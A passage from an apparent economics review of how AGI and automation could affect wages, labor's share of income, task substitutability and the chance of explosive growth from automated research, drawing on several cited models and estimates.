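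The CES formula shows their objection most clearly. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and labor enters the formula as 1/(BL). Writing this as 2/(2BL) gives the same number, so no data from today's economy could distinguish between the two. If AI then makes capital and labor perfect substitutes, ρ becomes 1. The first expression becomes BL and the second becomes 2 × 2BL, or 4BL, so the final wage is four times as high in the second version.

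In Korinek and Suh's calibration, that would change the final wage from 0.5 to 2, above the initial wage of 1.40. The choice is in effect an assumption about how much capital it takes to replace a worker. Korinek and Suh assume one unit, in an economy that starts with 4.6 units per worker. If it took four units, a worker would earn four times as much as a unit of capital. Trammell reports that Korinek confirmed there is no particular justification for how the calibration sets the final wage.

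The simulations are therefore good evidence that wages could rise for years and then drop suddenly without a change in the pace of technical progress, but not that wages would end up lower than they are today.

### Is labor's share too high for workers' own good?

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. They treat output per hour, y, as a function of capital per hour, k, and labor's share, λ:

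w = λ × y(k, λ).

Automation that reduces labor's share of income, λ, also raises output, so wages can rise or fall. The wage peaks where a 1 percent cut in labor's share raises output by 1 percent. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns, the wage-maximizing share depends only on capital per hour, k. In the Cobb–Douglas case, output per hour is Ak^(1−λ) and the wage-maximizing share is 1/ln k. If k is $200, that share is 19 percent.

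They fitted a CES function to US data for 1954–2019, and to pooled data for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. They estimate that labor's share is above the level that maximizes wages in all twelve countries. For the United States, they find that a 1 percent fall in the share, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent of income, raises wages by 2.4 percent. The US share fell by about 0.1 percent a year, which by their estimate accounts for 16 percent of real wage growth over the period. In the other countries it rose slightly, and they estimate that this reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

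These estimates depend on the units used to measure capital. In the Cobb–Douglas case, a 1 percent rise in labor's share, λ, changes the wage by 1 − λ ln k percent, where k is capital per hour. With a labor share of 60 percent and $200 of capital per hour, the wage falls by 2.2 percent, close to Autor and Kausik's US figure. With the same capital measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2 and the wage rises by 2.0 percent, so a falling share now lowers wages. The sign changes because the calculation holds A constant while λ changes, and the meaning of a constant A depends on the units. Trammell and Korinek's objection to the AGI calibration is similar: when the production function itself changes, there is no unique way to keep everything else the same. The theorem is still valid, but the 16 percent is weak evidence that a falling share raised wages.

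Even if the estimates were right, they would be of little use for predicting the effects of full automation. In the Cobb–Douglas example, reducing labor's share from 60 to 19 percent nearly triples the wage, but reducing it to 1 percent leaves the wage 62 percent lower than at the start. The labor share that maximizes wages falls only very slowly as capital increases. For it to reach 5 percent, the economy would need nearly $500 million of capital per hour of work. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets, and they expect wages to fall if labor's share is shrinking because firms have gained market power.

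### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, estimates about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall too low to live on within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. AGI here means technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work.

In the near term, wages could fall if AI workers multiply faster than the factories, railroads and other capital they need. Barnett thinks rapid innovation could outweigh this for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, land and energy become the limits, as land was before the Industrial Revolution. Wages in that era could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labor became scarcer.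 Machines need only energy and upkeep, so they could keep working at wages on which no person could survive.

Barnett argues that comparative advantage guarantees people work but not a living wage, in response to the common argument that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. The AI Frontiers commentary adds that wages could buy more even under full automation. A shoemaker who competes with machines earns less per pair, but other goods are cheaper too. This helps only if the things people need to survive also get cheaper.

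How likely wages are to fall to subsistence depends mostly on land and energy. Suppose the average wage is $50,000 and people can survive on $1,000, so wages would have to fall 50-fold. Suppose also that machines are perfect substitutes for people and that land's share of income is 5 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs is one, output would have to grow by a factor of about 10^32 before wages fell that far. If the elasticity is 0.5, they would fall that far after a 120-fold increase in the combined supply of machines and workers, which would raise output only 17-fold.

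The cost of subsistence could also rise. Barnett gives the example of AI systems bidding up the price of land until people cannot afford food. Suppose growing a person's food for a year requires land that rents for $100 today, and the amount of land cannot be reduced. If land's share of income stays constant, rents rise in proportion to output, so the rent on that land would exceed the average wage once output had grown about 370-fold. At 15 percent growth a year, that would take around 42 years. If people can grow food on much less land, the danger is far more remote.

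Barnett's long-run argument is therefore plausible if land or energy is hard to replace, but it doesn't establish whether the process would take a century or much longer. The 1-in-3 chance within 20 years has less support. That outcome requires full automation to arrive soon and outpace both capital accumulation and innovation, and Barnett offers the number as a guess.

As Barnett also emphasizes, low wages would not necessarily make people poor, because they could live on investments, government payments or charity. In *Life after work*, an essay on their automation company's website, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much richer even as wages collapse. For anyone without capital, that depends on other people's willingness to share.

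## How far machines can replace people across all tasks

The models that predict explosive growth, a slow acceleration or a vanishing labor share differ mainly in which tasks they let machines do. Arguments about this often confuse three questions. The first is how easily firms can replace labor with capital today, which is measured by the capital–labor elasticity, ε. The second is how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, which is measured by the task elasticity, σ. The third is whether some tasks will always need people, which can't be inferred from either elasticity.

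The task model shows why. With σ = 0.5, output is Y = 1/(b²/K + (1 − b)²/L), where b is the fraction of tasks that machines do. If machines can do only half of all tasks, b stays at 0.5 and ε is also 0.5. If machines can do every task, firms automate, as in Korinek and Suh's model, until an extra unit of capital adds as much output as an extra worker. Output is then Y = K + L, so capital and labor are perfect substitutes. With one unit of labor and 15 units of capital, output is 3.75 in the first case and 16 in the second, although σ is 0.5 in both.

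A low σ does not protect labor's share once machines can do every task. A low ε today may only mean that machines can't do every task yet.

### How substitutable capital and labor are today

The difficulty in estimating ε is that technology changes at the same time as wages and the rental price of capital. With A for capital-augmenting and B for labor-augmenting technology, the CES function implies

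growth of K/L = ε × growth of w/r + (1 − ε) × (growth of B − growth of A).

Young (2025) reports in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity* that capital per worker in the US private sector grew 1.7 percent a year between 1987 and 2021, while wages relative to the rental price of capital grew 0.9 percent. If A and B grew equally fast, ε was 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9. But ε = 0.5 fits the same numbers if B grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than A. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on quantities and prices cannot separate the two explanations without a further assumption about technology, so every estimate of ε depends on such an assumption.

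Young assumes that random shocks to the productivity of different inputs are uncorrelated, and estimates an elasticity of substitution (ε) of around 0.5 for 61 US industries. This estimate implies that capital became less productive over the years studied, which is puzzling. For neither input's productivity to have fallen, ε would have to be above 1.38. Jones and Tonetti explain the same pattern by suggesting that firms spread capital over more tasks, which resolves most of the puzzle.

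The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022), which collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close enough to one to make the convenient Cobb–Douglas function look reasonable. But imprecise studies tended to report larger elasticities, whereas imprecision alone should produce overestimates and underestimates about equally often. This pattern would be expected if researchers kept large positive results and set aside small or negative ones. Correcting for this publication bias lowers the average to 0.5.

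Gechert and colleagues get an even lower figure, 0.3, when they give more weight to the methods they prefer. Favoring estimates that compare industries instead of countries, and that use information about the return on capital instead of wages alone, is enough to produce this figure. Their 95 percent confidence interval extends up to 0.6, and they acknowledge that the choice of best practice is subjective. A narrower review of US studies, which Young cites, puts plausible values between 0.45 and 0.87. The evidence that ε is below one is therefore much firmer than the evidence for any particular value.

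### Piketty's higher estimate

Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) argued the opposite, that ε is between 1.3 and 1.6. Piketty wanted to explain why capital's share of income and the ratio of capital to output both fell in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in the first half of the 20th century, and both rose after 1980. If the ratio doubles and technology stays the same, an ε of 1.3 implies that capital's share rises by 17 percent, for example from 30 to 35 percent of income, while an ε of 0.5 implies that the share halves. Since the share had risen and fallen with the ratio, ε seemed to be above one.

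Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, reproduces Piketty's result and then disputes it. A regression on data from the four countries gives an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.34. But Piketty measured capital at its market value, which changes with share and house prices even if firms are using the same machines. When capital gains are excluded, the fall and later rise in the ratio of capital to output disappears in all four countries. Housing is a large part of the problem, because a rise in house prices does not replace workers. Rognlie (2015) finds that housing accounts for the entire long-term rise in capital's share after depreciation.

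Piketty's method also assumes that technology did not shift the shares. Using data on US manufacturing from 1970 to 2010, Raval estimates ε at 1.9 if technology favors neither input. If technology may favor one of them at a steady rate, the estimate drops to 0.56, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.07. But Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about technology make little systematic difference across the whole literature, so these assumptions may not be the main reason that published estimates disagree.

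A better argument for a high ε is that firms need time to adjust, so estimates from yearly changes could miss most of the response. Raval cites a study of long-run changes in US industries that found a higher elasticity than in the short run, but still only 0.40 to 0.65. The main recent exception is a 2014 estimate of 1.25 by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who compared countries in which the price of capital goods fell at different speeds. Their method is valid only if capital-augmenting technology did not also improve faster in some of those countries for related reasons.

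Even if Piketty were right, today's capital could not drive explosive growth. His figures are for income after depreciation. Raval converts them to between 1.7 and 2.1 for total output, the basis for ε in the growth models. In the CES economy where capital starts with 40 percent of income, output per unit of capital would then have a floor between 0.11 and 0.17, below the 0.25 that sustained growth needs at the saving and depreciation rates used earlier. Piketty also had little attachment to the number. In remarks quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, he said he did not believe in the basic neoclassical model and used its language to answer people who think that all would be well if the world worked that way.

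### How substitutable tasks are for each other

Far fewer estimates of σ exist. Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, knew of no earlier estimate for the tasks of different kinds of workers within firms. Humlum used Danish records from 1995 to 2015 that link workers to their employers, and divided manufacturing work into the tasks of production workers, tech workers (such as engineers and technicians), and everyone else. Humlum then estimated how far firms shift toward the other groups when one group's pay rises.

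Wages can mislead here because a firm may pay its engineers more because they have become more productive. Humlum avoids this problem by predicting each year's wages from the firm's earlier wages and staffing, which cannot reflect unforeseen changes in productivity. Humlum estimates that when production workers become 1 percent more expensive relative to engineers, firms employ 0.49 percent fewer of them relative to engineers.

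Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on the meta-analysis's estimate of ε, which they treat as an upper limit. Humlum's estimate is higher but still within the meta-analysis's margin of error for ε. The gap matters because unlimited cognitive work would add more than twice as much to GDP with a σ of 0.5 as with a σ of 0.3.

Neither number quite measures substitution across the whole economy, which is what the growth models require. A factory that cannot do without welders may lose customers to one whose product needs no welding, which makes the economy more flexible than any one factory. Humlum's model allows for this with a demand elasticity of 4, a conventional value, so customers switch between firms' products fairly readily. But the three broad groups of workers each include many narrower tasks, and it is probably harder to make up for missing electrical wiring with extra paint than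 to make up for missing technicians with extra assemblers. A σ below one seems likely, but 0.3 is hardly better supported than 0.5 or 0.7.

### Why past machines may be a poor guide to AI

All these estimates come from economies in which most capital consisted of buildings, vehicles and machines that needed someone to run them. Newer kinds of capital seem to behave differently. In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian finds that information technology and intellectual property, such as software, are gross substitutes for labor in European data (nine countries from 1996 to 2020 in an earlier version of the paper), while traditional capital is a gross complement. Industrial robots show a similar pattern. Adachi finds that they replace American production and transport workers more easily than other capital goods do, and that a 10 percent fall in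 the cost of using robots lowers wages in those occupations by 1.2 percent.

The average ε can therefore be low while ε for the fastest-growing kind of capital is high. As software and robots become a larger part of the capital stock, the average should rise even if no individual elasticity changes.

Jones and Tonetti draw the opposite lesson, taking computers' falling share of income as a sign that tasks are gross complements. The two findings are compatible, because Jones and Tonetti's figure covers computer equipment, while Jerbashian's category also includes intellectual property. A firm might spend less on computers and more on software, and still employ fewer clerks.

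A more basic reason for caution is that an elasticity describes how firms respond to prices given the machines they can buy. In the opening example, an economist in the first economy, where machines could do only half of the tasks, could have measured ε perfectly and still learned nothing about the second economy.

### How far machines reach now

Trammell and Korinek describe machines' abilities as expanding rapidly in cognitive work, from language to scientific discovery, and more slowly in robotics. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, a review from August 2026, Ruan similarly expects AGI to make reasoning, coding and scientific search abundant, and a wide range of physical tasks only "eventually". Explosive growth in the AK model and Restrepo's vanishing labor share both require machines to do the physical tasks too, so the dispute now depends less on AI's cognitive abilities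 than on what robots can do and at what price.

Even capable machines can take decades to spread. In Denmark, only 31 percent of manufacturing firms had adopted industrial robots almost 30 years after they first appeared, though these firms were mostly large and accounted for half of manufacturing sales. Humlum finds that when a firm adopts robots, its sales rise by about 20 percent. Its wage bill falls by about 20 percent for production workers and rises by about 30 percent for tech workers, so its total wage bill rises by 8 percent. One would expect this when machines take over some tasks and complement the remaining ones, but the effect would be different if robots could also do the tech workers' jobs.

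Slow adoption also limits what one can infer from lists of jobs that AI could do. Ruan points out that this kind of exposure measures what is technically possible, which firms may or may not act on. But if the obstacle is the cost and trouble of reorganizing a factory, it will delay the automation of tasks but not prevent it.

### New tasks

For two centuries, machines have taken over one kind of work after another without leaving people short of work. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built this pattern into a growth model in which automation displaces workers from existing tasks and the creation of new tasks restores demand for labor. Labor's share of income can stay up indefinitely if task creation and automation keep pace with each other.

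*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that most Americans now work in specialties that have appeared since 1940. The estimate comes from comparing successive editions of the US Census Bureau's index of about 30,000 job titles, which the Bureau uses to classify what people write on their census forms. Its staff add new titles as they come across them. "Technician, fingernail" entered in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. Most of the new specialties apply new expertise to an old activity, as solar electricians do, or turn a small niche into an occupation, and few are fundamentally new human activities.

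To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if it resembled what the occupation produces, and as automating the occupation if it resembled the tasks its workers perform. For example, a patent for strengthening fingernails augments beauticians, and one for a wash-and-wear coat automates laundry work. New job titles appeared where augmenting patents were common, but automating patents did not predict them. Employment and total wages grew in the augmented occupations and shrank in the automated ones. These results hold when the analysis uses only the variation in patenting that came from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which is reasonable evidence that the innovations caused the changes.

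Automation seems to have reduced demand for labor more strongly since 1980 than in the four decades before, while augmentation has not raised it any more than it did then. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too crude to be sure. Before 1980, much new work was in mid-paid factory and office jobs, but since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

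Earlier machines replaced particular abilities, so people could move to new tasks that needed the others. That process might not continue with machines that can do anything a person can, because they could take the new tasks as well. Restrepo's first premise covers all valuable work, including jobs that nobody has thought of yet. Autor and colleagues cannot test whether machines would take new tasks, because their data do not show tasks that went to machines from the start.

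New tasks could still support labor for a time if machines took a while to learn them. Suppose the number of tasks grows by 1 percent a year, roughly the pace that would put half of all jobs in new specialties after 70 years, and people do each task until machines can. People then do 26 percent of tasks at any moment if machines take 30 years to learn each one, but only 1 percent if machines take one year. The historical record comes from a time when this delay was long, often because someone had to design a special machine for each task. If AI learns a new job as quickly as a new employee does, the delay almost disappears, and so does the effect of new tasks on labor demand. Creating tasks faster would make little difference, since even at 5 percent growth a year, a one-year delay would leave people with only 5 percent of all tasks.

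New tasks may not help growth. If tasks are gross complements, each additional one is another potential weak link, and Jones and Tonetti note that adding tasks to their model could easily reduce output. They therefore treat new work as a better procedure for an old task. They also explored a version with new kinds of goods, which was more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

### Work that people may want a person to do

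Some work might stay human because customers insist on having a person do it. Trammell and Korinek repeat Korinek's list of candidates: childcare and other services in which people value human connection, sports and the arts, religious services, and overseeing AI as the final judge of its values. Ruan adds legitimacy and positional goods, goods that people value partly because others cannot have them.

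Restrepo doubts that the human touch is impossible to replicate with compute. He gives the example of an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He suggests that few patients would insist on a human therapist instead, and that few parents would refuse superhuman medical care for a sick child because it lacked warmth. In the model, the compute needed to replace one person (α) is therefore higher for such work but still finite.

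This argument is persuasive when the customer wants a result. A patient wants to recover, and a machine could also achieve the purpose of much of what nurses and childminders do, such as lifting, feeding and keeping watch. The argument is less persuasive when the person is part of what the customer is buying. People watch a marathon to see what a human body can do, so a faster machine cannot replace the runners, however much compute it uses. In Restrepo's notation, α is then infinite and the first premise fails. How far machines can replace people in care depends on how much of the work is valued for its result and how much for the person doing it. A lonely person may want company from someone who could have chosen to be elsewhere, and even a perfect imitation would not provide that if the lonely person knew it was an imitation.

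Preferences for human workers differ in how many jobs they could support. One athlete or singer can entertain millions, so performance may support a few very high incomes but not many jobs. Care could support many more, because a carer who is attending to one person usually can't attend to another. Religious communities decide for themselves who may lead a service and could keep requiring humans for a very long time, but they would need a limited number of clergy.

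How much work human oversight would provide depends on its form. If a few officials set goals for millions of machines, oversight would employ almost no one. If a person had to review every important decision, the work would grow with the economy, and reviewers' pay would rise with output because their work would limit production. But the output lost to this requirement would also grow, and the requirement would last only as long as people considered it worth the loss.

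Handmade goods are also an unreliable source of income for workers, because a buyer who wants a rare object can choose an old painting or a house by the sea instead of a hand-thrown pot. The money then goes to the owner of the painting or the land instead of a worker.

### How large a share such work could support

Suppose people spend 10 percent of their consumption on things that only a person can provide, and the supply of these stays fixed while everything else multiplies. What happens to that 10 percent depends on how willing people are to accept machine-made goods instead. With a constant elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of goods, the share of spending that goes to human work becomes:

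| Elasticity between human and machine-made goods | Machine-made goods rise 100-fold | Machine-made goods rise 10,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.1% |

If the elasticity is below one, the Baumol effect is strong enough that workers keep a large share even though machines produce almost everything else, but if it is above one, their share disappears. Displaced workers would also move into human services. If this raised the supply of those services tenfold, the shares would be the same as if the output of machine-made goods had grown by a factor ten times smaller. Estimates of σ cannot be used to tell which row is right, because they describe how firms combine tasks, while this elasticity describes what consumers would give up to have a person do the work.

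How much people value having a human do a task may vary from task to task and may change as they get used to machines. Children who grow up with AI tutors may value human teachers more or less than their parents did.

Even if households spent a large share of their consumption on human services, labor's share of income would be smaller than that, because investment does not have to involve people. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, households invest 56 percent of output. If they spent 30 percent of the rest on human services, labor's share of income could be at most 13 percent, and less after paying for buildings such as concert halls and nurseries.

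Trammell and Korinek compare people's prospects to those of horses and sailboats. Both do a much smaller share of tasks than they once did, yet total real spending on them has risen and fallen with taste and technology without approaching zero. In a standard growth model in which new goods keep appearing, spending on each old good stays constant while its share of total spending approaches zero. Demand for human services could likewise hold steady while their share of income becomes negligible. The comparison omits a difference that matters for wages, which is that breeders could reduce the number of horses to match demand, but the number of people looking for work would not adjust as easily.

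## Whether automating research is enough to make growth explode

Growth could explode even if production still required people, because better technology makes the same workers produce more. If machines did the research, each advance would help pay for more machine researchers, which would make further advances. Research may also be easier to automate than much other work, since it produces information, which a computer can often supply without a robot. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2024 study that ranked scientists and researchers first among 11 groups of occupations by exposure to language models.

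### How researchers produce growth

Economists describe research with an idea production function. In a common version, the level of technology, A, grows at the rate

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ,

where L is the number of researchers and ∝ means "is proportional to". The parameter λ measures the returns to more research effort. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make technology grow only 41 percent faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1.5, then after technology has doubled, the same number of researchers achieve little more than a third of the earlier growth rate.

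Steady growth therefore takes more and more researchers. The two effects cancel out when βg_A = λg_L, where g_L is the growth rate of the number of researchers, which gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_L.

The ratio λ/β is the research feedback. In this example it is 1/3, so technology grows 1 percent a year if the number of researchers grows 3 percent a year. If their number stays constant, technology keeps improving but its growth rate falls toward zero. Since researchers cannot outnumber the population, long-run growth depends on population growth.

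### When machines do the research

Suppose that capital replaces researchers but production still needs labor, so that output is proportional to AL, with L now standing for the whole workforce. Capital grows in line with output, so it is proportional to AL too. Putting capital in the place of researchers gives

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × (AL)^λ = A^(λ−β) × L^λ.

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with the level of technology, and growth is hyperbolic even with a constant population. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the economy can't add machine researchers fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, and long-run growth still depends on population.

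Automating research would raise growth in that last case as well. The long-run growth rate would rise from g_L × λ/β to g_L × λ/(β − λ). With population growth of 1 percent a year, that is a rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent if the research feedback is 1/3, and from 0.6 to 1.5 percent if the feedback is 3/5.

The condition for an explosion is weaker if production is Cobb–Douglas, because extra capital then adds to output as well as to research. With a fixed workforce, Y ∝ AK^α, where α is capital's share of income. If capital stays proportional to output, it is also proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and fully automated research gives

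g_A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β).

Growth explodes if λ/(1 − α) is greater than β, that is, if the research feedback exceeds labor's share of income, 1 − α. If α is 0.4, doubling technology eventually raises output 3.2-fold, and the feedback has to exceed only 0.6. This threshold applies when A is total factor productivity. A feedback estimated for labor-augmenting technology still has to exceed 1, because in a Cobb–Douglas economy a 1 percent rise in total factor productivity equals a 1/(1 − α) percent rise in labor-augmenting technology.

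If machines can do all production too, α is in effect 1 and any positive research feedback makes growth hyperbolic. If land and minerals are scarce, the feedback must exceed their share of income, which is below 5 percent today. If they became scarcer, growth would keep accelerating until their share exceeded the feedback. If the feedback were 1/3, resource owners would receive a third of all income by then.

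The economist Michael Kremer used a model of the same form in 1993 to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years. More food supported more people, and more people had more ideas about how to produce food. The loop ended when families stopped having more children as they grew richer. Machines would restore it, since their number can grow with output.

### Estimates of the research feedback

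| Technology | Research feedback (λ/β) | Research effort needed for each doubling of technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole US economy | 1/3 | 8 times as much |
| Whole US economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | 3/5 | 3.2 times as much |
| AI software | Above 1 | Less than twice as much |
| Semiconductors | 5 | 1.15 times as much |

The last column shows the increase in research effort needed to keep technology growing at a steady rate. When production still needs labor, doubling technology doubles the capital available for research, so growth explodes if each doubling takes less than twice as much effort as the one before.

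Nicholas Bloom and colleagues made the first estimate in 2020 by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of productivity. They measured effort as spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of college-educated men. Effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4 percent a year, while productivity has grown by a little over 1 percent a year.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that part of the apparent decline in research productivity comes from a change in who does research. The share of the US labor force in research has tripled since the 1960s, largely because far more people go to college. If the most able people would have become researchers anyway, each expansion of the research workforce brings in less able people.

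Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. People who leave research earned about 8 percent less beforehand than those who stay, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving are less able than average. Earnings among researchers have also become more unequal, as one would expect if the newcomers were less able. Their model implies that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Correcting for this makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which raises the 1/3 to roughly 3/5.

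An appendix to a later version of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2026) adds evidence from patents. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the drop may arise because later inventors have more to learn before they can contribute, which would be a case of ideas getting harder to find. The higher estimate is still the better guide to machine research, because a lab can run many copies of its best model instead of recruiting weaker ones.

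Neither estimate for the whole economy is above 1, so on this evidence automating research alone would not make growth explode if production still depended on labor. It could still cause a long burst of growth. A permanent tenfold increase in research effort eventually makes technology 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise be if the feedback is 1/3, and four times as advanced if it is 3/5. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, assuming software as efficient as the human brain. That is about the number of human researchers, and the stock of these chips has doubled roughly every ten months.

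The estimates for semiconductors and AI software are much higher. The efficiency of chips doubled about every 18 months while the number of people working on them grew only a fifth as fast, which gives a feedback of 5. For software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that the computation needed for a given AI capability has tended to halve each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly than software efficiency. But chipmakers also benefited from advances in other industries, and the chip estimate includes those gains as if chip researchers had produced them.

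AI researchers had a similar advantage because their compute for experiments kept growing. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years. If researchers are the only input, the feedback is 2. If progress instead depends equally on researchers and on compute for experiments, which doubles every ten months, the feedback is about 1.2 from both inputs together and only 0.6 from researchers alone. Automating the researchers would then not make software progress explode unless the number of experiments could grow as well. Better software may let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, in which case the feedback is 1.2 and progress does explode. But if researchers can learn about large models only by training large models, each experiment may still need almost as much compute.

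### Combining hardware, software and the rest of the economy

Better software and better chips each increase the number of AI workers, and those workers can then improve both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these technological feedback loops with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research and more chips. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

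A simplified version of the condition shows how the loops add up. Let f be the fraction of human tasks that AI takes over in an activity and r the research feedback. The subscripts S, H, A and Y stand for software research, hardware research, all other research, and production. If production and research are both Cobb–Douglas, growth explodes when

r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A/(1 − α) + f_Y > 1.

The left side is the number of further doublings of the AI workforce that follow from one doubling. For example, if AI does a tenth of hardware research and r_H is 5, doubling the AI workforce improves chips by half a doubling. The other terms work the same way, through better software and higher output that buys more chips.

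Now let r_H be 5, r_A be 1/3, α be 0.4 and r_S be 1.1, just above the threshold for software. If AI does the same fraction f of tasks everywhere, the condition becomes 7.7f > 1, so growth explodes once AI does 13 percent of tasks. Davidson and colleagues give the same threshold in a column about their paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks would be enough to double the long-run growth rate.

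With the same numbers, the AI workforce explodes if AI does about 16 percent of both software and hardware research, even if nothing else is automated. If only software research is automated, AI has to do 91 percent of it, and even full automation is not enough if r_S is below 1. An exploding AI workforce raises output only if AI also does some production or improves some other technology. Davidson and colleagues' main simulation therefore combines full automation of software research with 5 percent automation in other sectors, and simulated output becomes infinite within six years.

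That result depends heavily on Cobb–Douglas production. If the task elasticity were 0.5 instead of 1, the formula for infinite software implies that an unlimited supply of work that now earns 5 percent of income would raise output by only about 5 percent. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Automation would then have to spread well beyond research, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. The 13 percent threshold is therefore better evidence that several weak feedback loops can add up to a strong one than that an explosion is close. Davidson and colleagues also note that, even in the model without bottlenecks, an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach dramatic growth.

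### What could slow machine researchers down

Adding researchers would not make a ten-year drug trial finish in one year. If enough research consists of steps that have to follow one another, extra effort eventually stops raising the growth rate, so growth has a ceiling. Automating research would bring growth closer to that ceiling but would not raise it.

Estimates of λ/β cannot show how near that ceiling is, because they do not measure λ and β separately. A ratio of 1/3 could mean λ = 0.9 and β = 2.7, or λ = 0.1 and β = 0.3. In the first case, ten times as much research effort makes technology grow eight times as fast at first. In the second, technology grows only 26 percent faster at first, and the eventual gain takes far longer to arrive.

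Machines may face less of this problem than people do. Human researchers exchange information slowly through speech and writing, whereas a lab can build one larger system that shares everything. Such a system might also combine more existing ideas than any person can keep in mind. Trammell and Korinek think that both possibilities could push the research feedback above 1, the first by raising λ and the second by lowering β. Better technology could also raise the ceiling by speeding up experiments, for instance by replacing some trials with simulations. There is little evidence yet on how large these effects would be.

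Data could be another limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on data and on compute for experiments as two possible constraints on software progress. Recent AI models learned much of what they know from the internet, and further progress may require records of what people learn on the job. The supply of such data grows with economic activity, not with the number of AI researchers. If data is essential, software cannot advance far ahead of the rest of the economy.

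Future models could also need less data. Trammell and Korinek estimate that current algorithms need roughly 10,000 times as much data as people do, and cite evidence that the data needed for a given capability has halved about every year. At that rate, the gap would close in about 13 years, so a shortage of data is more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent it.

Laboratory work is a harder obstacle to overcome because it needs robots. Physical tasks are the main reason that research adds little to growth by 2030 in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. If physical work makes up 30 percent of the cost of research and the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive research tasks is 0.5, unlimited cognitive work raises total research effort only 3.3-fold. With a feedback of 1/3, technology eventually becomes about 50 percent more advanced than it would otherwise have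 been. This limit hardly applies to software research, which needs computers but little other equipment. It matters much more for medicine, materials and chip manufacturing, so it also affects how far an explosion in software could spread.

### Whether anyone would pay for the research

Even if machines could make technology improve ever faster, firms might not find it profitable to invest in the research. In models of creative destruction, an innovator earns money only until someone else comes up with something better. Suppose an invention costs $10 million and earns $5 million a year, so that it pays for itself in two years. If rivals using automated research overtake the inventor after one year, nobody will invest unless automation has cut the cost of inventing to less than $5 million.

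In many of these models, capital is already the only input to research, yet growth does not explode, because the need for profits limits the pace of innovation. In an appendix to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a case in which automation even lowers growth. Innovation has two stages in this case, and AI speeds up only one. Inventions then become obsolete sooner, which discourages investment in the other stage.

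Creative destruction discourages private investment in research, but it doesn't limit what is technically possible. Governments could pay for research whose benefits no firm could keep, as they already do. A firm with a secure lead could also keep replacing its own products without fearing that a rival would take its profits. There is therefore good reason to doubt that competitive markets would deliver the fastest possible growth, but creative destruction gives little reason to expect research to stay at its present pace.

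### Restrepo's automated science

Restrepo assumes that machines can do all scientific work and all production, yet growth in the model settles at a constant rate. The stock of knowledge, Z, obeys the same kind of idea production function, with λ equal to 1 and compute in place of researchers:

g_Z ∝ Z^(−β) × Q.

Q is total compute, of which science receives a fixed fraction. If compute grows at the rate g_Q, knowledge grows at g_Q/β in the long run. Output is proportional to knowledge times compute, so

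g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β).

If compute grows by 20 percent a year and β is 3, knowledge grows by 6.7 percent a year and output by 26.7 percent. Output would grow by only 20 percent if all the compute went to production. Putting nearly all of it into science would keep the long-run growth rate at 26.7 percent but leave little compute for production.

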